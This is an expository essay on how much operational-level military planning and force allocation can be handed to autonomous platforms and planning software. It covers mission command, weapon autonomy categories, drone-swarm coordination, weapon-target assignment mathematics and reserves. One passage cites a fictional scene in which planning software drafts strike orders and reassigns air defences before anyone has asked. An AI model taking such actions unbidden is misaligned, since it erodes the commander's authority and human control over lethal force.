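# Human command roles in autonomous operational-level military planning and force allocation

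## The operational level of war, command and reserves

Armed forces plan and fight at several levels, from the single engagement up to the aims of the whole war. At the operational level, in the middle, commanders arrange battles and movements into a campaign and decide which forces go to which part of it. People have always made these decisions. But armed forces now field autonomous platforms (vehicles, vessels and aircraft that carry out a task without continuous human control), and they are acquiring software that drafts plans and recommends where forces should go. They now face the practical question of how much of a campaign a commander can hand to such systems, and on what conditions.

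In a hypothetical case, a corps holds a ninety-kilometre front with three autonomous formations, groups of autonomous platforms that coordinate as a unit. The northern formation has stalled at a river, and enemy jamming cut its radio link forty minutes ago. The central one is holding. The southern one has found a gap and pushed eight kilometres through it. The only reserve, a brigade of crewed tanks and some uncrewed vehicles, is behind the centre. It can reach the south in three hours or the north in four, but cannot do both before tomorrow. The planning software at headquarters recommends sending it south. Each formation has handled its own fight competently, but none has the information to show whether the southern gap leads anywhere important, or whether the northern formation has been destroyed or has only lost its radio link. A person or a machine has to decide whether to send the brigade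 north, send it south or keep it in place.

### The levels of war

The decision whether the southern formation drives round an anti-tank position or attacks it is tactical. The decision whether to send the brigade south is operational. The decision whether the country should be fighting for this province at all, or should take a ceasefire now, is strategic, and in most states it belongs to the government.

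Purpose ties the levels of war together. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) defines an operation as "a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose or unifying theme". It also states that without context from the higher levels, tactical operations become disconnected and unfocused actions. Information must also travel upward, because results on the ground keep the larger objectives realistic. Above the tactical level, the value of a battle, even one that gains eight kilometres, therefore depends on how much it helps to win the campaign.

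The division of war into levels is a convention that changes. U.S. Army doctrine now has four levels because it divides the strategic level into a national and a theater one, and the Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment* describes all four as conceptual, without fixed boundaries. The Australian Army Research Centre goes further and regards the existence of the operational level as contingent rather than universal. When a nation fielded a single army and fought its battles one after another, military thinkers needed only strategy and tactics; the operational level arose as warfare grew more complex. The Centre may well be right, but whatever the level is called, the decision about the brigade arises wherever one headquarters has several fights in view and too few forces for all of them.

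Doctrine also changes fast, and it is not law. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, introduced the edition that has since replaced the 2022 manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* lists a December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The library also describes joint doctrine as official advice and states that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations".

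### Command and control

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0 Mission Command* (2019) distinguishes command from control, though people often treat them as one thing. It defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, with the responsibility that goes with it. Command is personal, in that "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Control is the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. It covers collecting and displaying reports, passing orders and coordinating units.

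Under these definitions, software can exercise a good deal of control, but it cannot command, because it holds no rank and no law gives it authority over anyone. The corps commander in the invented case therefore answers for the brigade, even if the software in effect chose its destination. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds still commands in the legal sense.

American officers often divide the subject into an "art of command" and a "science of control". The U.S. Army considers command more art than science because it depends on intangibles that require judgment, and control more science than art because staffs can measure and analyse what it deals with. FM 3-0 lists combat power ratios, weapons ranges and movement tables as typical measurable factors, and the effect of leadership on morale, the shock of an attack and the sympathies of the population as typical intangibles.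 Both phrases remain in use, although the 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 dropped their formal definitions. In *AI Command and Staff*, an essay on generative AI in military headquarters, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe the art as the "creative and skillful exercise of authority through timely decision-making and leadership", and the science as the systems and procedures that support it. They fear that armies will use AI to perfect the science and let the art waste away.

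The pair is less useful than it looks as a guide to what a commander can delegate. Sending the brigade south depends partly on fuel, road capacity and a three-hour march, which a computer can work out faster than a tired staff officer. It is also a bet that the silent formation in the north will survive the night. Both parts belong to the same decision, so a recommendation can get the calculations right while relying on an unexamined assumption about the northern formation.

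### Mission command and the commander's intent

No commander can make every decision in a battle, and those closest to events often understand them best. The U.S. Army therefore uses mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how and act without central direction, as far as the situation allows. The Army traces this approach to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which the German army wrote into its regulations in 1888. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that commanders should therefore issue only the most essential orders.

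One of the manual's examples, from the American Civil War, is at the operational level. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman that he meant all parts of the army to work together. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources, and Grant would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman promised to keep Johnston so busy that Johnston could send no part of his command against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. His reply showed that he understood his sector partly by its effect on the enemy's ability to move forces to other sectors. A formation that has only the instruction "defeat the force in front of you" lacks that understanding.

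Commanders pass this understanding to subordinates through the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions that count as success. It may also include the key tasks that the force as a whole must perform. The U.S. Army advises that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. The intent guides the staff as it develops options during planning, and it sets the limits of a subordinate's freedom during the fighting. Commanders write it themselves. William Slim, the British field marshal who fought in Burma, recalled that others wrote all his operation orders except for the paragraph that stated his intention.

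Within those limits, subordinates have a duty to take the initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation. They must first weigh whether the action serves the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The second question is harder for a formation that sees only its own sector. Wilcox and Metcalf, who hold that machines cannot take over mission command, ask what happens when an initiative needs forces from the reserve or from a neighbouring unit. This is the case in the southern breakthrough, where the formation may have acted entirely within its intent but needs a brigade it does not command to exploit the gap.

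Commanders must judge how much to delegate. Breaching fortified lines or crossing a river requires tighter control because units must time their actions closely, whereas a pursuit goes better when subordinates have more freedom. The U.S. Army also tells commanders to consider the enemy, the level of risk, any legal or ethical ambiguity, and the training, trust and shared understanding in the force. They can delegate authority but never responsibility, and they must identify the decisions that only they can make.

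The Army wrote these principles for human subordinates, and some apply to machines better than others. Test results are an obvious counterpart to competence, but mutual trust, as the manual describes it, has no obvious counterpart. That trust grows out of shared experience and depends partly on subordinates' belief that their commander will support them after an honest mistake.

### Allocating forces and keeping some back

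A course of action is a candidate plan that specifies which forces do what, where, when and in what order. A staff usually prepares several, and the commander selects one and adjusts it as events unfold.

Force allocation, the assignment of units, platforms and supplies to tasks or sectors, is central to any course of action. The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1 Operational Terms* gives the joint definition of allocation: "Distribution of limited forces and resources for employment among competing requirements." Because forces are limited and requirements compete, a drone assigned to the south is unavailable in the north. Air forces make this choice particularly explicit through air apportionment. Before anyone assigns an aircraft to a target, a commander decides what share or priority of the total air effort each kind of air operation will receive over a given period.

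A reserve is a force that the commander keeps uncommitted to respond to danger or exploit success. Commitment is the decision to send it into action, after which it is no longer free for other uses. One can think of a reserve as the part of the allocation that the commander has deliberately left open. Handing it to software therefore differs from handing over the rest, most of which meets needs that the staff can already list.

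### What "autonomous" means for a weapon

Most public argument about military autonomy concerns weapons, and its vocabulary comes largely from Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes autonomy as a spectrum, on which weapons are placed by how much control an operator has over the way they identify, track and attack a target. The directive has three categories, and remote control makes a fourth at the least autonomous end of the spectrum.

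| Category | Who selects the target | What the human does during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator | Steers the platform and fires the weapon |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | Approves the attack (*in the loop*); the weapon may then guide itself |
| Operator-supervised | The machine | Watches and can stop it (*on the loop*) |
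| Autonomous | The machine | Nothing further is necessary after activation |

Target selection distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives on what it finds), reportedly can do this. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 are closer to semi-autonomous. They could correct their course after losing the radio signal, but operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

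Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on its hardware and partly on people's decision to let it operate autonomously, which Just Security calls "the choice to let it do so". Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 says a human operator performs its strikes. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that the weapon had attacked convoys and retreating fighters autonomously, but the manufacturer rejects that reading.

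### Weapon, formation, planning software

These categories classify what one weapon does about one target, so they do not cover the decision about the brigade. Autonomy can also be present in two other places.

Autonomy can also operate at the level of the formation, where the platforms divide tasks among themselves, cover for losses and follow a moving target. Just Security describes a case that is hard to fit into the weapon categories. A brigade launches a swarm at a particular group of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one across the area, because the commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists in the form the commander saw. The problem would remain even if every drone worked exactly as designed, because it comes from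 how the formation reinterprets its task.

Autonomy can also be in the software that plans operations and allocates forces. Scale AI, an American company, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that take in data, then plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and propose courses of action to commanders at every echelon. Just Security points out that it is unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's definitions, because those definitions apply to weapons. In a fictional scene by Wilcox and Metcalf, a planning system drafts strike orders and reassigns air defences before anyone has asked, and another system gives the officer on duty sixty seconds to authorize fire. Nobody in the scene has formally delegated the allocation of forces, but accepting the system's allocation has become easier than refusing it.

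The three kinds of autonomy vary independently. A general with a paper map can send out fully autonomous drones, and planning software can allocate infantry battalions in which humans fire every shot. Even a strict rule requiring human approval of each attack would therefore not cover the decision about where to send the reserve brigade, so software could send it to the wrong sector while a person approved every target there.

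### Why the question arises now

Jamming is one pressure toward autonomy. A platform that depends on a radio link becomes useless when the enemy cuts the link, so armed forces have good reason to build platforms that carry on without it. The American field regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army quotes in ADP 6-0, addressed a similar problem. They advised against detailed instructions whenever the situation might change before an order arrived. Orders were to make the objective clear and leave the means open. Jamming creates the same problem for machines, and it also stops them from reporting back. The northern formation cannot receive new orders or report that it needs the reserve.

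The number of platforms is another reason to delegate to machines. Anduril describes its software as coordinating "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". One person cannot steer each platform, so the team or another program has to divide the work. Armies are also putting machines ahead of their soldiers. The March 2025 revision of FM 3-0, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*, urges units to make contact with the enemy through sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest element possible. If they do, headquarters will often first learn of a gap or a collapse from a machine.

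In July 2026 the U.S. Army announced that it was ready to extend its new command software, Next Generation Command and Control, across the force. The software replaces separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) presents faster decisions by commanders as its main benefit, with AI available at every echelon from the soldier to the corps. Wilcox and Metcalf object that advocates of AI planning treat speed as the central value without asking why a machine should make the decision.

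The case for speed is also stronger at some levels of war than at others. A human who takes a minute to respond to an incoming missile may be too late. The brigade needs three hours to reach the south, so a commander who spends ten minutes asking why the software prefers that sector adds about a twentieth to the delay.

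## How autonomous platforms are coordinated and assigned to tasks

A corps commander makes one large allocation when deciding where to send an uncommitted brigade, while each autonomous formation has to make small ones every few minutes. For example, one platform has to scout the far bank of a river while others attack the guns that cover it, and when the enemy shoots a platform down, another has to take over its task. The method a formation uses to assign these tasks also determines how much a human can see and change, and how the formation behaves once its radio links fail.

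*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) groups the possible methods of coordinating autonomous platforms into four types, ranging from a single controller to none. The systems that armed forces and companies have fielded or tested since then fit these types reasonably well.

### One central controller

In centralized coordination, every platform reports to one planner, which gives each platform its own task. The planner may be a person, a program, or a program whose proposals a person approves. A human gets a fuller view than under any other method because all the reports arrive in one place. The human can also redirect one platform without disturbing the rest.

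Ukraine uses a version of this to carry supplies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them on one screen and takes over by hand only in the last minutes of the mission. The ministry says the system helped one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its cargo deliveries within a month.

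Attack drones can work the same way. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes how Auterion, which makes drone control software, showed a Bloomberg reporter five quadcopters attacking a working Cold War tank on a farm in Maryland. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone, picked five patches of the tank and pressed a button. Each drone then flew itself about 200 metres to its own patch, and they struck one after another with chalk charges. The operator had done the whole allocation before the attack began, so the drones did not have to divide the targets among themselves.

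Central control needs a lot of bandwidth because the planner must receive reports and send back orders. A platform that loses the link gets no new task and can only finish its last one, wait or go home, depending on what its programmers chose. Auterion's drones don't need the link for the final 200 metres because they need no more instructions. The Ukrainian ministry, by contrast, attributes its drones' steadiness under jamming to secure communications, so that system still depends on a link. Scharre adds that central control can work poorly even when the links are good, because detailed plans become prone to failure once the battle changes.

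### A hierarchy of group leaders

In a hierarchy, a leader controls the vehicles in each small group and takes orders from a higher controller, who directs only whole groups. In *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms*, Beal (2012) proposes a set of commands and a display for the human at the top. A human "officer" divides the swarm into units, hands some of them to other officers, and orders each unit to spread out, move, or stay within reach of another unit. The display simplifies each unit's data by showing, for example, its average remaining fuel, a map of its sensor readings, or the view from one vehicle that the officer picks. When a vehicle is under two conflicting orders, it follows the one given to the smaller unit.

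Beal's vehicles put their own safety and fuel first, and follow orders only as far as those needs allow. A vehicle that receives no orders stays idle and safe. This is a sensible default for fighting forest fires, one of Beal's examples, but his safety rules cover collisions, fuel and faults, not enemy action. In combat, an idle formation on a riverbank may be ceding the river to the enemy. The design also assumes that neighbouring vehicles can communicate fairly reliably and with little overhead. Beal demonstrated the manoeuvres on a simulated swarm of 100 vehicles.

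Army writers have since imagined the same structure on a far larger scale. Bolen (2025), in *Achtung—Swarm!*, proposes an unmanned regiment of 1,012 aircraft in nine subgroups, with three regiments to a division and three divisions to a corps, for a total of more than 9,000 aircraft. One kind of subgroup consists of remotely piloted vehicles through which humans can control or retask the others, and another relays signals where connections are poor. This force exists only as a proposal. Human retasking at this scale requires setting aside aircraft for the purpose, and an enemy who finds those aircraft and shoots them down can cut off human control.

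Shield AI, an American company, tested a small version of the relay idea in Oklahoma in 2026. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports the company's account of the test, in which a long-endurance V-BAT aircraft circled above and linked the ground station to fast strike drones. When jamming disrupted the direct signal from the ground, the company says, the V-BAT passed new tasks to the strike drones, and the software reassigned targets in flight with no human involved. A leader or relay between the operator and the rest of a formation keeps the formation controllable for longer. If it is lost, each group below it can continue its current task, but the groups can no longer help one another until something replaces it.

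### Agreement among the platforms

Platforms can also assign tasks among themselves, with no single platform deciding, by exchanging short messages and applying a common rule to them. The rule may be a vote or an auction in which each platform computes how much it could contribute to each task and the best bids win. The inputs are a shared list of tasks and each platform's own estimates. Scharre recommends the method for low-bandwidth links, since a bid takes far less capacity than a video feed.

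Human influence moves to an earlier stage, when an operator writes the task list, sets priorities and picks the rule for assigning tasks. If the link allows, the operator can then see which platform took which task. The operator can best change the outcome by changing the list or the priorities, because overriding one drone leaves the others acting on an agreement that no longer holds.

Software from the company Swarmer, which Ukrainian units use in combat, lets drones divide a strike among themselves. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, the operator sets a zone, marks targets in the video from a reconnaissance drone, orders the strike and can abort it. The bombers then decide which of them attacks and when, based on their distance to the target, battery charge and remaining bombs. The operator can transmit to the group only once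 a minute. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) reports that the drones can also change the arrangement during the mission, for instance when a battery runs low.

These groups are small. A Ukrainian officer interviewed by the Journal usually flew three drones and knew of units that had flown eight, and the company had tested 25, according to an extract in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*.

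A group like this can keep reaching agreement if only the link to the operator fails. If the links between the platforms fail, the group splits into parts, each of which reaches an agreement that it cannot share with the others.

### Emergent behaviour

In emergent coordination, each platform follows a few local rules based on what it can see, such as keeping a certain distance from its neighbours and moving toward whatever looks like a target. Together their movements form a pattern, as in a flock of birds, without anyone assigning tasks. Platforms can also coordinate by leaving marks in their surroundings, as termites do when they build.

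The human chooses the rules beforehand and may be able to adjust them during the mission. Scharre suggests simulated "pheromones" that make targets attractive and threats repellent. An observer can see where the swarm is but will struggle to predict what any one member will do next, and there is no assignment to inspect or correct. But the enemy also has no controller to destroy, and platforms that coordinate only by watching one another send no signals to jam.

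It is unclear how useful such a swarm would be in battle. Scharre compares it to the American paratroopers who were scattered across Normandy on D-Day and fought on in small groups that the Germans found almost impossible to counter. Hurst (2017), in *Robotic Swarms in Offensive Maneuver*, expects that a manoeuvring swarm without internal links would amount to a human-wave attack, deadly in scale but unable to mass quickly at a decisive point. Hurst's view is more convincing, because the paratroopers had briefings, maps and some idea of the landing's purpose, none of which a rule about spacing provides. Emergent behaviour seems better suited to searching an area or saturating a defence, where it hardly matters which platform arrives first.

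The four methods can also be combined. Scharre imagines emergent coordination handling tactics, a central program moving groups, and humans making the strategic choices. He also thinks the best swarm would use bandwidth when it is available and fall back on local decisions when it is not. The northern formation in the invented case would have to switch to local decisions just when the corps could no longer observe the switch, and would then act within whatever bounds the commander had set beforehand.

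### The dispute over what counts as a swarm

People who work on these systems disagree about whether anyone has fielded a swarm. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) say that after interviewing at least a hundred specialists they have seen no true drone swarm anywhere. They exclude drone light shows, groups that follow a leader, and a hundred drones under one operator. They require the group as a whole to keep a common picture of the situation and jointly decide what to do next, so that it has no single point of failure and adapts when members or links drop out. By this test, the first two of Scharre's methods do not produce swarms, and emergent behaviour probably does not either, since its members share no picture. Bates runs a company that sells the kind of software the article calls for, which is a reason for caution, although the distinction is real.

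A year later Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, wrote that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They too have a commercial interest, and say openly that they develop such systems. In the scene they describe, software uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to work out which is best placed to continue, while a person confirms the target and decides whether to attack. The mission count covers everything the software supported, so it does not show how many missions involved drones dividing work among themselves.

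In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast finds that nobody has used drone swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He would call today's technology "single operator, multi-platform" operation, and he thinks this less glamorous capability deserves more credit than it gets. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, but one person can now control a hundred.

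Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, told Janes that swarming means AI coordinates several drones to strike a target without an operator's involvement. His definition is stricter than Bates and Quick's about the operator's role. Swarmer's groups would not meet it, even if they met Bates and Quick's, because an operator orders each strike.

Past American experience supports the sceptics. The U.S. Navy's SWARM trials used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones (Defense One, 2026). The Pentagon's current effort, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is a competition with up to $100 million in awards for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. The competition was still under way in November 2026, with results due when it ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let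 One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

In the available accounts, small groups of drones in Ukraine choose the sequence and timing of attacks that a human has ordered. None of the accounts describes a large formation that reassigns its own tasks across a front in combat. When assessing delegation, it is more useful to ask which choices a group makes without its operator than whether it counts as a swarm.

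### Assignment as an optimisation problem

Under the first three methods, something has to work out which group should take which task. Operations researchers have studied this since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem, and the same mathematics applies to any task that a group can succeed or fail at. In its usual form, the problem is to choose the assignment that minimises

$$\sum_{j} v_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

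subject to the groups available:

$$\sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every group } i, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $j$ indexes the tasks and $i$ indexes the groups. The value $v_j$ is the importance of accomplishing task $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that group $i$ accomplishes task $j$ if the plan sends it there. The decision variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the plan sends group $i$ to task $j$ and 0 otherwise.

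The term $(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$ is the chance that a group sent to the task fails. For a group that is not sent, the exponent is 0 and the term equals 1, so it has no effect. Multiplying these terms over all the groups ($\prod$) gives the chance that every group sent to the task fails. Multiplying by $v_j$ gives the expected loss on that task, and $\sum$ adds up the expected losses on all tasks. The constraint prevents any group from being assigned to more than one task.

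Suppose the northern formation has three identical groups left and two tasks. Stopping an armoured column approaching the crossing is worth 10, and silencing the jammer that cut the formation's radio link is worth 6. Each group has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at either task.

| Groups sent to the column | Groups sent to the jammer | Expected loss, column | Expected loss, jammer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
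| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

The best plan sends two groups against the column and one against the jammer, because each extra group sent against the column reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. The first reduces it by 5, the second by 2.5 and the third by only 1.25, while the first group sent against the jammer reduces it by 3.

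The number of possible plans grows very quickly as groups and tasks are added. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that solves every large case quickly. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that solving a case with 200 weapons and 200 targets directly takes at least several tens of minutes. Recent methods restate the problem so that the computer chooses among whole packages of weapons for each target and generates only the packages that could improve the plan. These methods handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets, so for most purposes computing power is no longer the obstacle. Because new targets keep appearing in a real attack, Pytlak and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, looking some way ahead each time.

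### An auction, step by step

A central computer can solve the assignment problem only if it has all the numbers. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction for platforms without one. The platforms share a list of targets and their values, but each starts out with the hit probabilities and costs of only its own weapons. Each bid is the amount by which the total expected loss would fall if the bidding group took a given task, which economists would call the group's marginal return.

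In the example, the expected loss is the full 16 before any group has a task. Each group calculates that it could reduce this loss by 5 by attacking the column or by 3 by attacking the jammer, and sends both bids to the others. All three groups then rank the bids identically, from largest to smallest. The three bids of 5 are tied, and we assume that the lower-numbered group wins ties.

Group 1 gets the column. Each group then strikes out the rest of group 1's bids and all other bids on the column, because a second attacker there would no longer reduce the expected loss by 5. The highest remaining bid is group 2's 3 for the jammer, so group 2 gets the jammer, and no bids remain. The first assignment lowers the expected loss by 5 and the second by 3, leaving it at 8. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from bids accepted in this way always add up exactly, so the groups can accept several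 in one round without recalculating.

Group 3 is still free, so the groups bid again. Sending a second group against the column would now remove 2.5 from the loss, and sending a second group against the jammer would remove 1.5. Groups 1 and 2 don't bid, because the loss would rise if either switched. Group 3 joins the attack on the column, the loss falls to 5.5, and no group bids in the next round. The groups have reached the best plan in the table with none of them in charge. In larger problems, the auction stops at a plan that no single reassignment can improve, but that plan may not be the best one.

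In the designers' simulations, the auction nearly matched the best plan after one or two rounds on problems small enough for a computer to check every possible plan, with up to five targets and three platforms. On 100 random problems with up to 30 targets and 15 platforms, it beat two older methods at every stage, although one of them was at a disadvantage because it can send only one weapon to each target. The simulations varied the numbers of targets, platforms and weapons, but not the reliability of the radio links, which an enemy would attack.

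### Where the method breaks

The auction is vulnerable to lost communication links. Each platform waits for bids from all the others so that they all work from the same list, which means one destroyed or jammed platform can hold up the whole auction. Programmers could add a time limit, but groups would then decide from partial lists. If all three groups in the example lose contact with one another, each calculates that 5 is greater than 3 and heads for the column. The expected loss is then 7.25 instead of 5.5, although each group has made the best choice it could on its own. Groups may also see different targets, or report one target as two. These problems lend some support to Bates and Quick's insistence on a shared picture.

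The probabilities are estimates, and the best plan can depend on them. If a group's real chance against the column were 0.9, it would be better to send one group there and two against the jammer, with an expected loss of 2.5 instead of 3.1. That plan would also be better if the chance were 0.1, because a second group sent against the column would then add little. The formula also assumes that groups succeed or fail independently, an assumption that *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states explicitly. Suppose the column has a defence that stops either every attacker or none, with even odds. The second group sent there then adds nothing, and the true expected loss under the chosen plan is 8, even though the computer correctly calculates 5.5 from the formula.

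Better data can improve the probability estimates but cannot determine the values, which depend on what the force is trying to achieve. In the example, sending two groups against the column and one against the jammer is the best plan as long as the column is worth between one and four times as much as the jammer. Above four times, all three groups should attack the column. Below one, two should attack the jammer. Someone who changes the jammer's value from 6 to 11 therefore moves one of the three groups from the column to the jammer without giving an order.

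For a formation fighting its own battle at the river, valuing the jammer at 6 may be reasonable, since the column can destroy the formation and the jammer cannot. The corps commander, who needs word from the north before committing the brigade, might value the jammer at 12 and accept more risk from the column. Doctrine reserves this kind of judgement about the campaign for commanders, but here it is a parameter that an engineer may have set months earlier or another program may calculate. In air defence, Pytlak and colleagues explain, the choice of targets builds on an earlier step called threat assessment, which uses each incoming object's type, path and apparent intent to estimate how likely it is to hit something the defender wants to protect. These estimates do not determine how much each protected site is worth.

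Mammadov and colleagues add the cost of each weapon used to the expected loss, so someone must also decide how many lost drones equal one surviving tank. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes an alternative that treats damage and cost as separate goals. The method calculates the set of plans in which neither can improve without worsening the other, and a person who can see the trade-off then chooses among them. This is slower, and an officer making hundreds of such choices an hour would probably give up on it. Pytlak and colleagues' basic model requires every launcher to have a target, so none can be held in reserve.

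The Pentagon's Orchestrator would set these values in software. It is meant to turn a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for machines. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the general in charge of the group behind it says he wants operators to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. If the software uses a formula of this kind, it must convert a statement such as "the jammer matters too" into a number such as 6 or 12. A commander who sees only the resulting routes on a map cannot tell which number the software used. A display could also show the thresholds, for example that the plan changes once the jammer is worth more than the column.

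Even well-chosen values may not make a formation's assignments serve the campaign. In *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative*, Jensen (2023) criticised Ukrainian units for using drones to scout and to strike targets of opportunity. Each strike may well have been the best use of that drone at that moment, but Jensen argued that launching drones in pulses timed with probing attacks along the front could have opened the way to a deeper advance.

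The formula does not account for this problem because it values each task separately, while many tasks in a campaign matter only in combination. Suppose the brigade can cross the river only if the column and the jammer are both out of action. Sending two groups against the column and one against the jammer gives a 37.5 percent chance of that. Sending one against the column and two against the jammer gives the same chance, so the difference between 5.5 and 6.5 no longer matters. Sending all three against the column, which looks only moderately worse in the table, gives no chance of disabling both. A planner can write a different formula for this case, but only after somebody has decided that the crossing is what matters.

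## Holding, committing and moving reserves

An allocation that gives every group a task leaves no forces to respond to surprises. The northern formation's best plan used all three of its groups, so none would have been free to meet a second armoured column. The corps commander still has an uncommitted brigade, which is valuable partly because nobody has yet decided where it should go.

### Why commanders hold forces back

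The U.S. Army's *FM 3-90 Tactics* (2023) calls for commanders at every echelon down to the battalion to keep a reserve in defence, although defenders usually face a stronger enemy and can barely spare the troops. It also states that a defensive plan should be able to succeed without the reserve. A unit that the plan needs later is therefore not a reserve, even if it is idle now, and a commander who sends it to an emergency breaks the plan. A reserve may block a breakthrough, relieve worn-out units, cover a withdrawal or, most often, counterattack. Junior commanders mostly use theirs to restore the line, while senior commanders look for a chance to take the initiative.

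A commander who knows less about the situation needs a larger reserve. A tactics column in the magazine Armchair General suggests holding back a quarter to a third of the force when a unit advances to find an enemy whose position is unclear, and less for a deliberate attack on an enemy it has studied.

Commanders can take more risk with their own reserve while the headquarters above them still has one. If the corps sends its reserve brigade south, the few groups the central formation has held back become more valuable, even though nothing in the central sector has changed. Software that manages those groups would need to receive the corps decision, or it would keep committing them as if the corps could still send help.

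### Decision points and the cost of turning back

Staffs try to work out in advance when a reserve should move. They pick a decision point, an event or place at which the commander must choose, and write down the conditions for each choice. Baillergeon and Sutherland (2006), in *Tactics 101*, give an example for a division defending with three brigades. The reserve goes to the centre if the enemy has crossed a given line there and is shifting more forces toward the breach. On the division's own side, the brigade with the most important task must still hold its sector, another must be too heavily engaged to move, and both flanks must be steady. The staff records the reserve's task, to block the breach south of a second line, with these conditions.

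A program could watch for most of these conditions and would probably notice them sooner than a staff officer reading reports. It could also check that the planned roads are open. But someone wrote the conditions before the battle, and a commander may see that all of them hold and still suspect that the attack in the centre is a feint.

A commander loses more time by reversing a commitment than by delaying it. The hypothetical brigade is four hours from the north. If the commander waits an hour and then sends it there, it arrives after five hours. If it first drives south for an hour and then returns through the centre, it arrives after six. Once the brigade is fighting, it may be unable to leave without letting the enemy through.

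Other units also adjust when a commander commits the reserve. According to Armchair General, a reserve that goes into action almost always becomes the main effort and should then get priority for supplies and support. The commander should also try to form a new reserve, which is hard in the middle of a battle. Defenders sometimes have to commit and rebuild their reserve several times, so a commitment need not be permanent. It lasts until the unit can break contact, recover and return, which depends partly on the enemy.

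### From a spare drone to a reserve brigade

Moving a platform from one task to another inside a formation is the smallest decision of this kind, and nobody outside the formation has to change plans. If the formation sends a scout to replace a lost attacker, it weakens its own reconnaissance for a while, but it can usually notice the effect and correct for it.

A tactical reserve, such as a dozen attack drones that the northern formation keeps behind the river, serves one commander's sector. Releasing it leaves that sector without its own reserve for unexpected threats. The formation can judge the local need better than anyone else, but if it guesses wrong it may have to ask the corps for help, which can leave the corps with less for other sectors.

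Moving the operational reserve changes the situation in every sector. If a commander sends the reserve brigade south, for example, the centre loses the force behind it and the north loses the only force that could relieve it before the next day, even though neither has received new orders. The new sector may also contain more civilians, which affects the commander's legal duties.

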